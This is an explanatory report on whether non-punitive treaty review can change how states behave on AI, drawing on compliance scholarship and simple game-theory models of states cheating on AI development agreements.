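# Whether non-punitive treaty review can change how states behave on AI

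## What treaty review is and what counts as success

Treaty review is the process of checking what states are doing about their obligations after they join a treaty. In many fields, a standing committee reads reports from governments, questions their officials, publishes its findings and offers advice or help. The review is non-punitive if the committee cannot itself impose penalties. States have accepted such review for decades in fields including human rights and environmental protection. Now that they have begun to write treaties on artificial intelligence (AI), the question is whether non-punitive review can change what they do about AI.

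One AI treaty exists so far. The Council of Europe, a body of 46 European states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention sets general duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever people build or use AI systems. It is not yet in force. It needs ratification by five states, at least three of them Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). As of October 2026, it had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Treaties that would limit the development of the most capable ("frontier") AI models remain proposals. Evidence on whether review works therefore has to come from other fields.

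### The review cycle

United Nations human rights treaties use periodic review, in which a committee examines every party on a cycle, whether or not anyone suspects a breach. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, reviews some 175 states in turn. The UN secretariat (2014) divides such a review into four parts: the state's report, a "constructive dialogue", the committee's concluding observations and the follow-up. The *Treaty Bodies Guide* (2017) from ISHR, a Geneva organisation that supports human rights advocates, also lists the other sources of information a committee uses.

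A cycle begins with the self-report, in which a government describes what it has done to meet its obligations. Because the government decides what to include, the committee also takes in outside material, much of it from campaign groups and other organisations that work in the country. The committee then usually sends written questions, known as a list of issues. Since 2005, one committee has also used these lists to revive lapsed dialogues. It sends the state a list with a precise deadline and, if the state answers in writing, invites a delegation to discuss the answers (United Nations, 2010).

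The delegation then answers the committee's questions in person. Afterwards the committee adopts its concluding observations, a published document of findings and recommendations. In March 2026 the Human Rights Committee adopted them for Andorra, Canada, Chad, Moldova and Slovakia, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). In the follow-up stage the committee asks what the government has done about the recommendations, and the next review builds on the previous one. A government that has ignored a recommendation can expect the committee to repeat it, along with some bad publicity, but no fine and no loss of rights under the treaty.

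### Compliance, implementation and effectiveness

Compliance means that a state's conduct matches what the treaty requires. Implementation is the work of putting the treaty into practice by passing laws, setting up agencies and enforcing rules. Effectiveness is the degree to which the treaty causes desired changes in conduct that would not otherwise have happened. These definitions come from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala (Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*). He prefers this modest sense of effectiveness to the more natural one, solving the underlying problem, because many other factors affect whether a problem is solved.

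The European Union's entry into the AI convention shows how a party can comply with a treaty without changing anything. The Union adopted its own general law on AI, the AI Act, in June 2024, before the convention opened for signature. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union approved the convention in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which provided that the Union would implement it "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. One reason the Council gave was that the convention's substance largely coincides with the Act's. Because the main implementing law was already in place, compliance could be close to complete on the first day, but effectiveness would be about nil, since the Union had made its rules anyway. The convention would have a real effect if a later majority wanted to cut the Act back below what the convention requires and held off because of it, but an outside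 observer would see only that the law had not changed.

This pattern is common, and Raustiala traces it to consent. States write their own rules and can set them at a level they already meet. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance looked nearly perfect but the quotas changed almost nothing. Such treaties lack depth, which is the difference between what a treaty requires of a state and what the state would have done without it.

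A law can also improve behavior without achieving full compliance. In the late 1980s, Los Angeles could exceed the federal ozone limit on 180 days in a year. By 1999, the estimate was below 60. The city was in breach throughout, but its air had become much cleaner, and Raustiala gives the Clean Air Act some of the credit. Judging the law only by whether the city met the standard would miss this improvement. By the same reasoning, a demanding AI treaty that many parties fail to meet in full could achieve more than an easy one that all of them keep.

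Putnam (2019), in *Resurrecting Compliance*, argues that scholars who think compliance is not worth measuring have over-corrected, making it harder to observe how law affects behaviour. Her point holds for review bodies in particular, because a committee can hold a government only to a rule and so spends its time examining compliance. Judging whether the rule or the examination made any difference is the job of whoever evaluates the committee.

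Complying with the treaty is also different from complying with the committee's recommendations. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, discusses a distinction between "first order" compliance, with the standing rules, and "second order" compliance, with a third party's decision about how those rules apply. Second-order compliance is easier to measure, because a decision is often precise where a treaty is vague. But a state may carry out four minor recommendations out of five and leave a serious breach unaddressed. A high rate of accepted recommendations is therefore weak evidence that the state's conduct now complies with the treaty.

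### Review, conditional benefits and sanctions

Non-punitive review involves neither conditional benefits nor sanctions. The reviewing body can only question, publish, advise and help. A conditional benefit is money, trade, technology or status that a state keeps only while it complies or follows an agreed plan. A sanction is a cost that others impose because of a breach, by taking away something that did not otherwise depend on the state's conduct under the treaty, such as ordinary trade in unrelated goods.

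These categories do not depend on how much a measure hurts. A minister may well fear a damning public report more than the loss of a small grant. In *Do International Courts Enhance Compliance with International Law?*, Alter counts a court's ruling as a sanction in itself. She also treats the threat of withdrawing inducements as an enforcement tool in the economic sense, alongside sanctions proper, so on her view a conditional benefit is already part of enforcement. Conditional benefits still deserve a separate category because governments may agree to a fund with conditions when they would refuse a treaty with penalties.

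An expert committee might find that a state has not set up the system for reporting AI accidents that a treaty requires, and a development fund with its own board might then stop paying for the state's new computing centre. If the board weighed the finding with other matters and made its own decision, the committee has only carried out review, and the fund has withdrawn a conditional benefit. If the fund's rules instead require it to stop payment after any such finding, review is joined to a conditional benefit. The committee still has no formal power over the money, but its finding triggers the cut, and the government will prepare for the committee's questions with the grant in mind. If the state then sets up the system, the change is evidence for the combination and cannot be credited to questioning and publicity alone. Some doubt remains even when the board decides for itself, since a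 government that expects the board to read the finding has the same reason to worry about losing the grant.

In the case of oil pollution at sea, the pressure to comply came from outside the treaty system. Tanker crews used to dump the oil left in their tanks after unloading. In Alter's retelling of Ronald Mitchell's research, the first international remedy asked crews to follow a cheaper and cleaner procedure. It failed because captains gained nothing by obeying and governments could hardly see what happened on the open sea. The second remedy, which required special equipment on the ships, cost far more but worked. Anyone could see whether a tanker had the equipment, important ports refused entry to ships without it, insurers would not cover those ships, and oil companies would not use uninsured ones. The treaty system itself imposed none of these penalties, so anyone who looked only at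 its formal powers would wrongly count the case as a success for follow-up without penalties.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

The first difficulty is that states choose which treaties to join. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that states generally complied with international regulation and had done so with little enforcement. But they rejected the inference that enforcement was unnecessary, calling it "dangerously contaminated by endogeneity and selection problems". They argued that states pick and shape treaties to fit what they already mean to do, so their later compliance is little evidence of what the treaty or its follow-up achieved.

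*Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010) distinguishes between obstacles to joining a treaty and consequences for breaching it. An obstacle such as a hard fight over ratification screens out governments that do not intend to comply, because they will not go through it. Consequences after a breach can constrain governments that have already joined. Both produce a group of well-behaved members, but only the second changes their incentives. The same problem arises when judging whether a treaty's design works. One study that Simmons reviews found that peace agreements with demilitarised zones, joint monitoring commissions and outside guarantees led to longer-lasting peace, but the parties most determined to stop fighting probably also sign the strongest agreements. If only willing states accepted a strict AI review, it would be similarly unclear whether the review had changed their behaviour.

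Selection also occurs within the treaty, because states choose whether to report. At the end of 2023, 143 of the 197 states that belonged to UN human rights treaties had a total of 483 overdue reports, according to figures that ISHR cites from a meeting of committee chairs. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) cites recent research that links reporting with better human rights practices. This counts against the older view that self-reports are worthless, but the same link would appear if governments that were already improving were more likely to report.

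Reporting does not guarantee a prompt review. In June 2025, United Nations committees had 316 state reports waiting for review, and a cash shortage then led to the cancellation of that year's third session. A study that counts every state that has reported as under review will mix states that have faced questions with states that are still waiting.

Records of what states do after a finding are also biased, and scholars disagree about the direction. Simmons noted in 1998 that governments willing to make concessions are the most likely to submit to a third party's decision, which would make findings look more powerful than they are. Alter argues that compliance with court rulings instead understates what the court achieves, because the easy disputes settle early and only the hardest reach a ruling. Periodic review may suffer less from both problems because every party is due for examination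 whether or not there is a dispute, but some bias remains because a state can stay away by not reporting.

Nobody can observe what the same state would have done in the same years without the treaty, however much data they collect. Compliance may therefore have nothing to do with the treaty. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties, but Raustiala explains that this was because their economies had collapsed and their factories were producing less waste. A treaty's real effects can also be hidden. Simmons describes a study of 148 international conflicts in which ratifying the laws of war made no difference to how far armies deliberately killed civilians, once the researchers had controlled for military strategy. She objects that if ratification made some governments less willing to besiege cities, controlling for strategy would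 hide that effect. Statistical corrections for selection exist, but she calls them "highly imperfect".

### What would count as changed behaviour

A government that delivers a report, sends a polite delegation or promises to consider a recommendation shows only that it took part in the process. A new law shows more, but a law that nobody enforces is implementation only on paper. To show that behaviour has changed, a reviewer needs evidence of what the state does, preferably from a source other than its government. According to evidence that Raustiala cites, the Soviet Union systematically falsified its whale catch reports to appear within its quota, so a reviewer who relied on them would have wrongly concluded that it was complying.

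A change is easier to attribute to a review if the government had not already planned it, made it after the committee asked, and did something close to what the committee asked for. The case is stronger still if evidence from domestic politics shows who used the committee's finding and how. In a separate study of the Convention against Torture, Creamer and Simmons (2019) look for this kind of evidence by tracing information from the international review through civil society and other channels to domestic implementation. Such evidence makes coincidence a less plausible explanation, though it cannot prove that the government would not have acted without the review.

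The other route is comparison. Raustiala recommends natural experiments, in which one thing changes while most others stay the same. When Montana replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of drivers above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent in the opening months. Most drivers carried on much as before, so the old limit had restrained only a few. The cancelled UN session may offer a similar experiment, because the cause was a cash shortage at the United Nations, which had nothing to do with how the states awaiting review were treating their citizens. Comparing states whose review was delayed with similar states whose review went ahead would therefore be fairer than comparing states that report with states that do not.

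How a state behaves under pressure is also evidence, because it shows whether the state complies out of commitment or convenience. Between 2002 and 2006 the United States pressed other governments, in some cases by threatening to withdraw military aid, to promise not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. For members of the court, the promise conflicted with a duty they had already accepted. Simmons reports Judith Kelley's finding that members with a strong attachment to the rule of law tended to refuse. In Kelley's case studies, Botswana agreed, while Australia, Costa Rica and Estonia refused and cited their earlier legal obligations as the main reason. These cases concern the effect of a legal commitment rather than a review committee, but the same test can be applied to review. For AI, a persuasive case would be a government that had no plans to make developers report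 serious accidents, introduced the duty after a critical finding, and kept enforcing it when a large domestic company objected, while a similar country not yet under review did nothing.

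## How review could work without punishment

The best-known case for review without penalties comes from the American lawyers Abram Chayes, a former legal adviser to the State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the Air Force. In *On Compliance* (1993), they argued that governments seldom break treaties on purpose, so anyone who wants better compliance should find out what went wrong and help to fix it. They expanded the argument into a book, *The New Sovereignty*, two years later. Scholars call their view the managerial account. According to the rival enforcement account, states comply with demanding treaties only if they expect to lose more than they gain by cheating.

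### Why states might comply by default

The managerial account assumes that states tend to keep their treaties. Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone could prove this. A researcher measuring the general rate of compliance would have to decide, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. The opposite assumption, that states keep treaties only when it suits them, is just as hard to test. Chayes and Chayes prefer their own assumption because it draws attention to what officials can do about compliance, and they give three reasons why it is plausible.

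The first is that decisions take effort. A government has little time for analysis, so once it has adopted a rule, it usually follows it instead of weighing the pros and cons again each time. An official who proposes an open violation has to persuade colleagues who would rather carry on as before.

Treaties also reflect the interests of the states that write them, because no state has to join. Negotiating can change what a government thinks its interests are. Before the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, the State Department drafted the American position and cleared it with nine other bodies, including the space agency and the budget office. Officials who have debated a position and agreed on it have some reason to carry it out.

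The last reason is a sense of legal obligation. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted tight limits on missile defences. Without the treaty, a new Soviet defence system would have led to a limited American military response. Under the treaty, the same system would have broken a promise, and Chayes and Chayes expected that to damage all areas of relations between the two countries for years.

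These reasons explain why a government would continue an existing practice better than why it would start a new one. A ministry that has never assessed an AI system has no routine to continue. The argument from interests is also open to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's objection that states comply with such treaties because the treaties require so little.

### Why states fall short, and what would help

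Chayes and Chayes accept that some violations are deliberate, and that some governments sign human rights treaties to please an audience and have little intention of keeping them. But they think more failures come from unclear rules, limited capacity or the time large changes take, and each of these causes calls for a different response.

Treaty rules can be unclear. The ABM Treaty, for example, required each side to place its early-warning radars "along the periphery" of its territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and it was arguable whether that counted as the periphery. Punishment cannot settle what a word means, so the parties need a way to interpret the rule, such as a court, continued discussion, or a treaty body with the power to decide. The board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used such a power to rule that the Fund could attach economic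 conditions to its lending. More detailed drafting helps only up to a point, because precise rules create loopholes. World trade rules banned import quotas, so the Nixon administration had Japanese steel companies limit their sales to the United States "voluntarily".

Capacity matters most when a treaty requires a government to change what other people do. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 per cent, it has to pass laws, write regulations and enforce them against power stations and drivers. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required even its poorest members to report how much of these chemicals they consumed each year. Four years after the signing, only about half the members had fully done so. A group of experts found that most of the missing reports were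 from developing countries without the knowledge or technical staff to collect the data. The treaty came to provide the expertise and money they needed.

Circumstances can also change, and even willing governments need time. When the Soviet Union broke up, its duty to destroy nuclear weapons passed to new states, many of which might have lacked the skills or money to do it. Treaty drafters can allow for this with transition periods, later deadlines and rules that start light and tighten over time. The 1985 ozone convention set no limits. The 1987 protocol required members to halve their consumption of the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000 instead.

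The later book describes the causes slightly differently, claiming that states mostly fail to comply through a lack of "capability or clarity or priority" (quoted in a review essay, *Who Killed Sovereignty*, Perez 1996). Lack of priority probably covers many governments that could comply and don't object to doing so, but have more urgent work. Training or a clearer rule would do little for them. A fixed date on which a minister must answer questions in public might help, because it gives officials a reason to prioritize the work.

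As lawyers, Chayes and Chayes treat unclear rules, weak capacity and lack of time as possible defences to a charge of breach. If the other parties accept a defence offered in good faith, then strictly speaking there was no violation. Chayes and Chayes also do not expect perfect compliance. American police tolerate average speeds of perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit on major highways, and a treaty can similarly survive some breaches if they do not threaten its basic bargain.

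On this view, a review body's main job is to find out why a government has failed to comply with a treaty. It asks the government to explain the lapse, and other governments and outside groups test the explanation. If this reveals an honest mistake or a real shortage of resources, the government gets help. If the government runs out of excuses, it must either comply or defy the treaty openly, which Chayes and Chayes think is uncomfortable even for a powerful state.

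### The case against sanctions

Chayes and Chayes (1995) spend three chapters of *The New Sovereignty* on sanctions before rejecting them as a general strategy. Treaties rarely grant the power to impose sanctions, members rarely use that power when they have it, and the sanctions they do impose are likely to fail. A country that cuts off trade loses trade itself, and a great power usually has to organise the effort. Great powers do this only occasionally, so two states that commit the same breach may be treated very differently. This makes sanctions look like a tool of powerful states and weakens respect for the treaty.

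Sanctions can also start a cycle of retaliation. The United States has imposed trade sanctions on its own authority against countries it accused of breaking world trade rules. Critics replied that these sanctions themselves broke the rules, which required members to settle disputes jointly. A target that agrees with the critics has grounds to retaliate, and the United States then has grounds to respond. The danger is greatest when the first breach was an honest misreading of the rules, because each side then believes the other cheated first.

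Some of the cases in *On Compliance* suggest that threats of punishment can change what states do. Japan kept whaling through years of "fruitless exhortation" in the international whaling body, then agreed to a temporary halt after the United States threatened trade sanctions. In 1989 Japan accepted a ban on ivory imports. The head of its environment agency spoke of avoiding isolation, but the United States had also hinted at trade sanctions, and other treaty members had threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto. These cases are consistent with the claim that sanctions are costly and rare, but not with the book's stronger claim that coercion is "misguided".

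### What openness can do

If a treaty does not use sanctions, it has to rely largely on openness. Chayes and Chayes say openness serves three purposes: coordination, reassurance and deterrence. Coordination is the easiest, because the parties already want to act alike. If several governments would accept any common format for reporting AI accidents, each needs only to know which one the others are using. Openness can also deter a government that is tempted to cheat, because if it expects others to find out, it must also expect them to trust it less or respond in kind. The review body's findings make these consequences more likely, although the body does not impose them itself.

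Reassurance is for a government that is willing to comply as long as others do. Suppose, as a simple game, states A and B must each decide whether to hold back from developing a dangerous kind of AI model or race ahead. Each cares most about avoiding a race. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each state.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A 4, B 4 | A 0, B 3 |
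| **A races** | A 3, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

A would hold back if it were sure that B would, because 4 is better than 3, and would race if it were sure that B would, because 2 is better than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A's choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which equals *p* + 2. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above two-thirds.

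With *p* at 0.5, A races, because racing has an expected value of 2.5 and holding back has 2. If credible evidence then raises *p* to 0.9, A holds back, because holding back now has an expected value of 3.6 and racing has 2.9. Nobody has threatened or paid A, and the numbers in the table have not changed. B makes the same calculation about A, so the evidence has to reach both sides.

A promise from B would not be enough, because B would make it even if it planned to race. B would then get 3 instead of 2 if A held back. The evidence must also be stronger when a mistake would be more dangerous. If holding back alone were worth −4 instead of 0, A would need *p* above six-sevenths, or about 86 per cent. A self-report may be enough on a minor matter, but a state that fears for its security will want verification, with evidence that the other side does not control.

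The result also depends on what the states want. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, A would race even with proof that B was holding back. Perez finds the book "remarkably sanguine" about how far openness reduces the temptation to cheat. The book argues that if reassurance works in arms control, where the stakes are highest, it should work in more ordinary fields, but that follows only if those fields are assurance games too.

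### Who supplies the information

Treaties differ widely in who produces the evidence that review needs. *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002) attributes these differences to whether governments want to protect the people or states that a breach would harm, and whether those victims can easily tell that they have been harmed and by whom.

In trade, an exporter that loses sales to an illegal import barrier usually knows which country caused the loss, and its own government generally wants to help. Trade treaties can therefore rely on victims' complaints. Companies take their evidence to their governments, which bring cases to the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO also reviews members' trade policies, but an official quoted by Dai says these reviews do not try to judge whether particular measures follow the rules.

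Governments set up central monitoring when they want protection from treaty breaches that they cannot easily detect themselves. A secret nuclear weapons programme threatens other states, yet they may notice nothing until the first test. They have therefore given money and authority to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check declared nuclear material and can ask for special inspections. Similarly, governments that lend money cannot tell from abroad whether borrowers are keeping to agreed policies, so IMF staff visit and study the accounts.

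Human rights treaties rely on self-reports because the government that would have to authorise stronger monitoring is often the one committing the abuse. Victims know what happened, but they need campaign groups to collect and publish their accounts. The UN Human Rights Committee found Japan's first report, in 1980, vague and general. Before Japan submitted its second in 1987, twelve Japanese organisations obtained copies and published their own reports. The International Labour Organization (ILO) builds in a similar check by seating workers and employers alongside governments on the committee concerned. ILO members' reporting record is among the best of any treaty body, which Dai attributes partly to this arrangement.

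Environmental treaties often lack both advantages. Governments want protection from their neighbours' pollution but also want to spare their own industries, and victims may be unable to trace the damage. An American government audit of seven environmental treaties found that only 13 of 57 parties had filed any report in 1990. Campaign groups make up for some of the missing reporting, as when Greenpeace caught Russia dumping nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan. But these groups choose their targets and do not cover every party.

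Dai explains which monitoring arrangements states will accept, and does not claim that these catch the most breaches. On this theory, it would be a mistake to copy nuclear inspections into any treaty that seems to need them, since governments with little interest in exposing breaches will not pay for inspectors. An AI treaty could need several arrangements at once. If a public agency's AI system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person feels the loss, perhaps without knowing the cause, and the government responsible has little reason to publicise it, as with human rights abuses. A secret project to build a dangerous model is closer to the nuclear case, because it threatens other states that may see nothing until late.

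### A missed AI risk assessment

Suppose a treaty requires every government to assess the risks of the AI systems its public agencies use and to report the results each year. One state misses the deadline. When the review committee asks why, the responsible ministry answers that it has four lawyers and nobody who can test an AI system. It shows the committee its budget, a list of the systems in use and records of two failed attempts to hire engineers.

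The rule is clear enough, since the ministry knows which systems it should have assessed. It lacks the capacity to assess them, so the remedy is to lend it engineers, share test results from states that use the same products, and train permanent staff. More time would help only if combined with this support, because a ministry with no engineers will miss the next deadline too. A fine would take money it needs for hiring. If the diagnosis is right, adequate reports should start arriving once the new staff are working. If they don't, the committee should suspect that the work is not a priority, or that the cause is more serious.

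Now suppose the state does have engineers, and they are working on a secret military AI programme that the treaty also requires it to report. It misses the same deadline and gives the same excuse. A committee that followed the managerial account would again predict that help will lead to full reporting. The government could accept the money, send people on the courses and file a competent report on the chatbots in its tax offices, but leave out the military programme. The committee would record an improvement, and some of the people it had trained might go to work on that programme.

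Chayes and Chayes would reply that persistent questioning eventually exposes such a state. Their main example is another Soviet radar, at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but after years of argument it admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. However, the United States already knew where the radar was and which way it pointed, and it had tied progress on future arms agreements to a solution. Questions alone would be much less effective against a programme that no outsider had seen.

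North Korea is a harder case for Chayes and Chayes. It had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons, but it delayed the required inspection agreement until 1992, years after the deadline. In 1993, when the IAEA demanded access to suspect sites, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice hours before it took effect. Chayes and Chayes cited the case as evidence that even a "hermit state" could not completely resist international pressure. Perez replied that it was also a power struggle over a broken legal duty. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

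## Why demanding treaties may need a threat

Most states keep most of their treaties without anyone having to punish them, so a defender of the managerial account could treat North Korea as a rare exception. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, the standard statement of the enforcement account, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that record but doubted that it would continue if treaties became more demanding.

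### The argument from easy treaties

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom tell a story about a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. Her district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds about equally few in both. She concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky, and she didn't account for how hard the pieces were.

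Governments also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they seldom spend years on one they expect members to keep breaking. Where each member would gain by cheating while the others comply, a more demanding treaty makes cheating more tempting, so preventing it requires a larger threatened penalty. Governments are often unable or unwilling to provide that penalty. If all of this is true, they would mostly sign treaties that require little. An observer would then see high compliance and little punishment, even if every demanding treaty would collapse without a threat.

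The premise about temptation is the most open to dispute. It describes a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. In an assurance game, by contrast, a state that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom admit that their argument "fizzles" if prisoners' dilemmas are rare in the fields that matter, and that these dilemmas are hard to count because governments' real preferences are hard to observe.

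In their account, a treaty's depth corresponds to the difficulty of a piece of music. To measure depth, an analyst has to estimate what a state would have done without the treaty, based on either its conduct when it signed or its earlier trend. SALT II, the arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, shows why the choice between these estimates matters. Although it required each side to cut its launchers and bombers, it let the number of long-range missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads grow by 40 per cent by 1985, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Both sides had been planning roughly that build-up anyway.

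### How much punishment a tariff cut needs

To show how depth affects punishment, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom model two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same percentage. Each government gains when the other's tariff falls, but it would gain more by also keeping its own high to please domestic industries. If one cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a fixed number of periods.

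Let *C* be what a country gets per period when both comply, *D* what it gets in the period when it cheats and the other complies, and *N* what it gets when neither cooperates. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of benefit in the next period. A punishment lasting *n* periods deters cheating if

*D* − *C* ≤ (*C* − *N*)(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

The left side is the immediate gain from cheating. The right side is the benefit of the treaty that the cheater loses during the punishment, discounted because it comes later. The cheater only has to lose at least as much as it gained, so the punishment does not have to be fair or match the offence.

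Downs, Rocke and Barsoom set δ at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent then needs two periods of punishment. The sum in the second bracket is 0.95 + 0.9025, or about 1.85, so two periods are enough if the gain from cheating is no more than 1.85 times the treaty's benefit per period. A longer punishment raises the sum, but it cannot exceed 0.95/0.05, which is 19. The gain from cheating reaches 19 times the benefit per period when the treaty cuts tariffs by 37.19 per cent. Any deeper cut would fail even if both countries knew that a single breach would end the treaty forever.

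The limit exists because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of complying as tariff cuts deepen. In the version of the model in the article's appendix, the gain from cheating rises with the square of the cut, so doubling the cut quadruples the gain. The 37.19 per cent figure comes from payoffs that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assumed and is not an estimate for real tariffs. It also depends on the treaty's loss being the only punishment. A fine, or the loss of some other agreement, would add to the right side of the inequality and make deeper cuts possible.

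### Cheating on an AI agreement

The same reasoning applies to two states that agree to hold back from developing more powerful AI. Suppose each gets 3 per period while both hold back and 1 while both race. A state that secretly races while its rival holds back gets 5, and the rival gets 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, if both hold back forever, the agreement is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30, to each state.

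Now suppose one state cheats, and the other discovers this after *k* periods and races from then on. The cheater gets 5 for *k* periods and 1 in every later period, which is worth

(5 − 4 × 0.9^*k*)/0.1

Cheating is the better choice if this total is more than 30, which happens when 0.9^*k* is below one half, that is, when *k* is at least 7. If the other state discovers the cheating but does nothing, the cheater keeps getting 5 and its total is 50, however early the discovery comes.

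Exposure alone might still harm a cheating state, for example through embarrassment or lost trust. The last column of the table shows how large a one-time harm at discovery would have to be to make cheating no better than complying if the other state did not respond. The formula is 20/0.9^*k*, because cheating gains 20 in total and the harm comes *k* periods later.

| Periods before discovery | Value of cheating if the rival then races | Cost of exposure needed if the rival does nothing |
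|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 27.4 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| 7 | 30.9 | 41.8 |
| 12 | 38.7 | 70.8 |

To deter a violation, exposure would have to harm a state more than losing the whole agreement would, even if the violation were discovered after one period. Complying forever is worth 30 and racing forever is worth 10, so losing the agreement would leave the state 20 worse off.

A review committee might persuade the cheater to stop. If the cheater resumes holding back after seven periods and the other state forgives it, cheating is worth 40.4, still well above 30. A committee could therefore correct every breach it found without giving states a reason to avoid breaches in the first place. To remove the gain, exposure would need to impose a loss of 2.2 if it came after one period and 21.8 if it came after seven.

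A much smaller loss is enough to deter cheating when there is less to gain from it. If cheating earned 3.1 per period instead of 5, it would be worth only 31 in total. The loss from exposure after seven periods would then need to be only 2.1, even if the state never stopped cheating. A critical report might well do a government that much harm.

The threat to race must also be believable. In this example it is, because the other state gets 1 from racing against a cheater and 0 from holding back. But if a race were so dangerous that both sides got −1 from it, the other state would do better to hold back and get 0. The cheater could foresee this and would not be deterred. The threat to race therefore becomes less credible as racing becomes more dangerous.

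### When a lead becomes irreversible

So far, the other state has always been able to cancel the cheater's advantage by racing. Suppose instead that four periods of undetected cheating produce a lead that the other state can never close, so that the cheater gets 5 in every later period. If cheating is discovered after three periods, it is worth 20.8, which is still less than complying. If it is discovered after four, it is worth 50 whatever the other state does. Discovery must therefore come within three periods to deter cheating, instead of six. If discovery after three periods were not certain, its probability would have to be at least 69 per cent to deter cheating.

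*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a similar problem for a pause in frontier AI development by two powers. A country's payoff is 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival fails to answer in time, 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from an open race and 0.6 from waiting while the rival advances. With these payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating, because a cheater stands to gain less than it stands to lose. But at that detection rate, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. An agreement that meets this threshold could therefore still be poor protection against a government that was reckless or misjudged the odds.

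Gan also finds that the time available to respond to cheating shrinks during the pause. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. In the main example, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. A check that takes ten months to find a breach would be quick enough at first but too slow a year later. The payoffs and growth rates are illustrative, but the problem arises whenever computing power keeps growing while development is supposed to be paused.

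*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible AI agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. A leader and a state that thinks it is losing may see that chance differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which players choose in each round between safe development, which moves them one step, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half. The final prize is worth 100, and each round is worth 4. The main result is that falling behind drives unsafe development, which suggests that two states with the same treaty duties may not be equally tempted to break them. A laboratory game is only weak evidence about governments, but it gives a reason to worry most about a state that believes its rival is ahead.

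### Do deeper treaties have stronger penalties?

If governments share the enforcement account, deeper treaties should carry stronger penalties. Downs (1998) tested this in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* on fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, and five were too vague to classify. The other ten provided for specific sanctions, fines or enforcement in domestic law. Depth and enforcement scores had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect.

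The result is weaker than it looks, because Downs scored depth by how far behaviour had changed since each agreement was signed. An ambitious treaty that failed because it had no penalties would count as shallow. The correlation could mean that penalties produce change, or that governments already planning to change accepted penalties they never expected to face.

The history of a single treaty system gives a fairer comparison. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. When members agreed to much deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also created the WTO, where a ruling stands unless every member rejects it. If the loser neither withdraws the offending measure nor offers compensation, the other side automatically gets permission to retaliate. According to Downs, the negotiating record suggests that members would not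 have reached an agreement without these provisions. This is good evidence that governments thought deep commitments needed penalties, although they could have been wrong.

Arms control offers some counterexamples. The START treaty of 1991 cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by about 40 per cent, with no enforcement provisions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom concede that deep agreements like this exist, but they wonder how deep this one was, since the Soviet political system was about to disappear. They may be right, but a sceptic could use the same kind of argument to dismiss almost any success without penalties as shallow.

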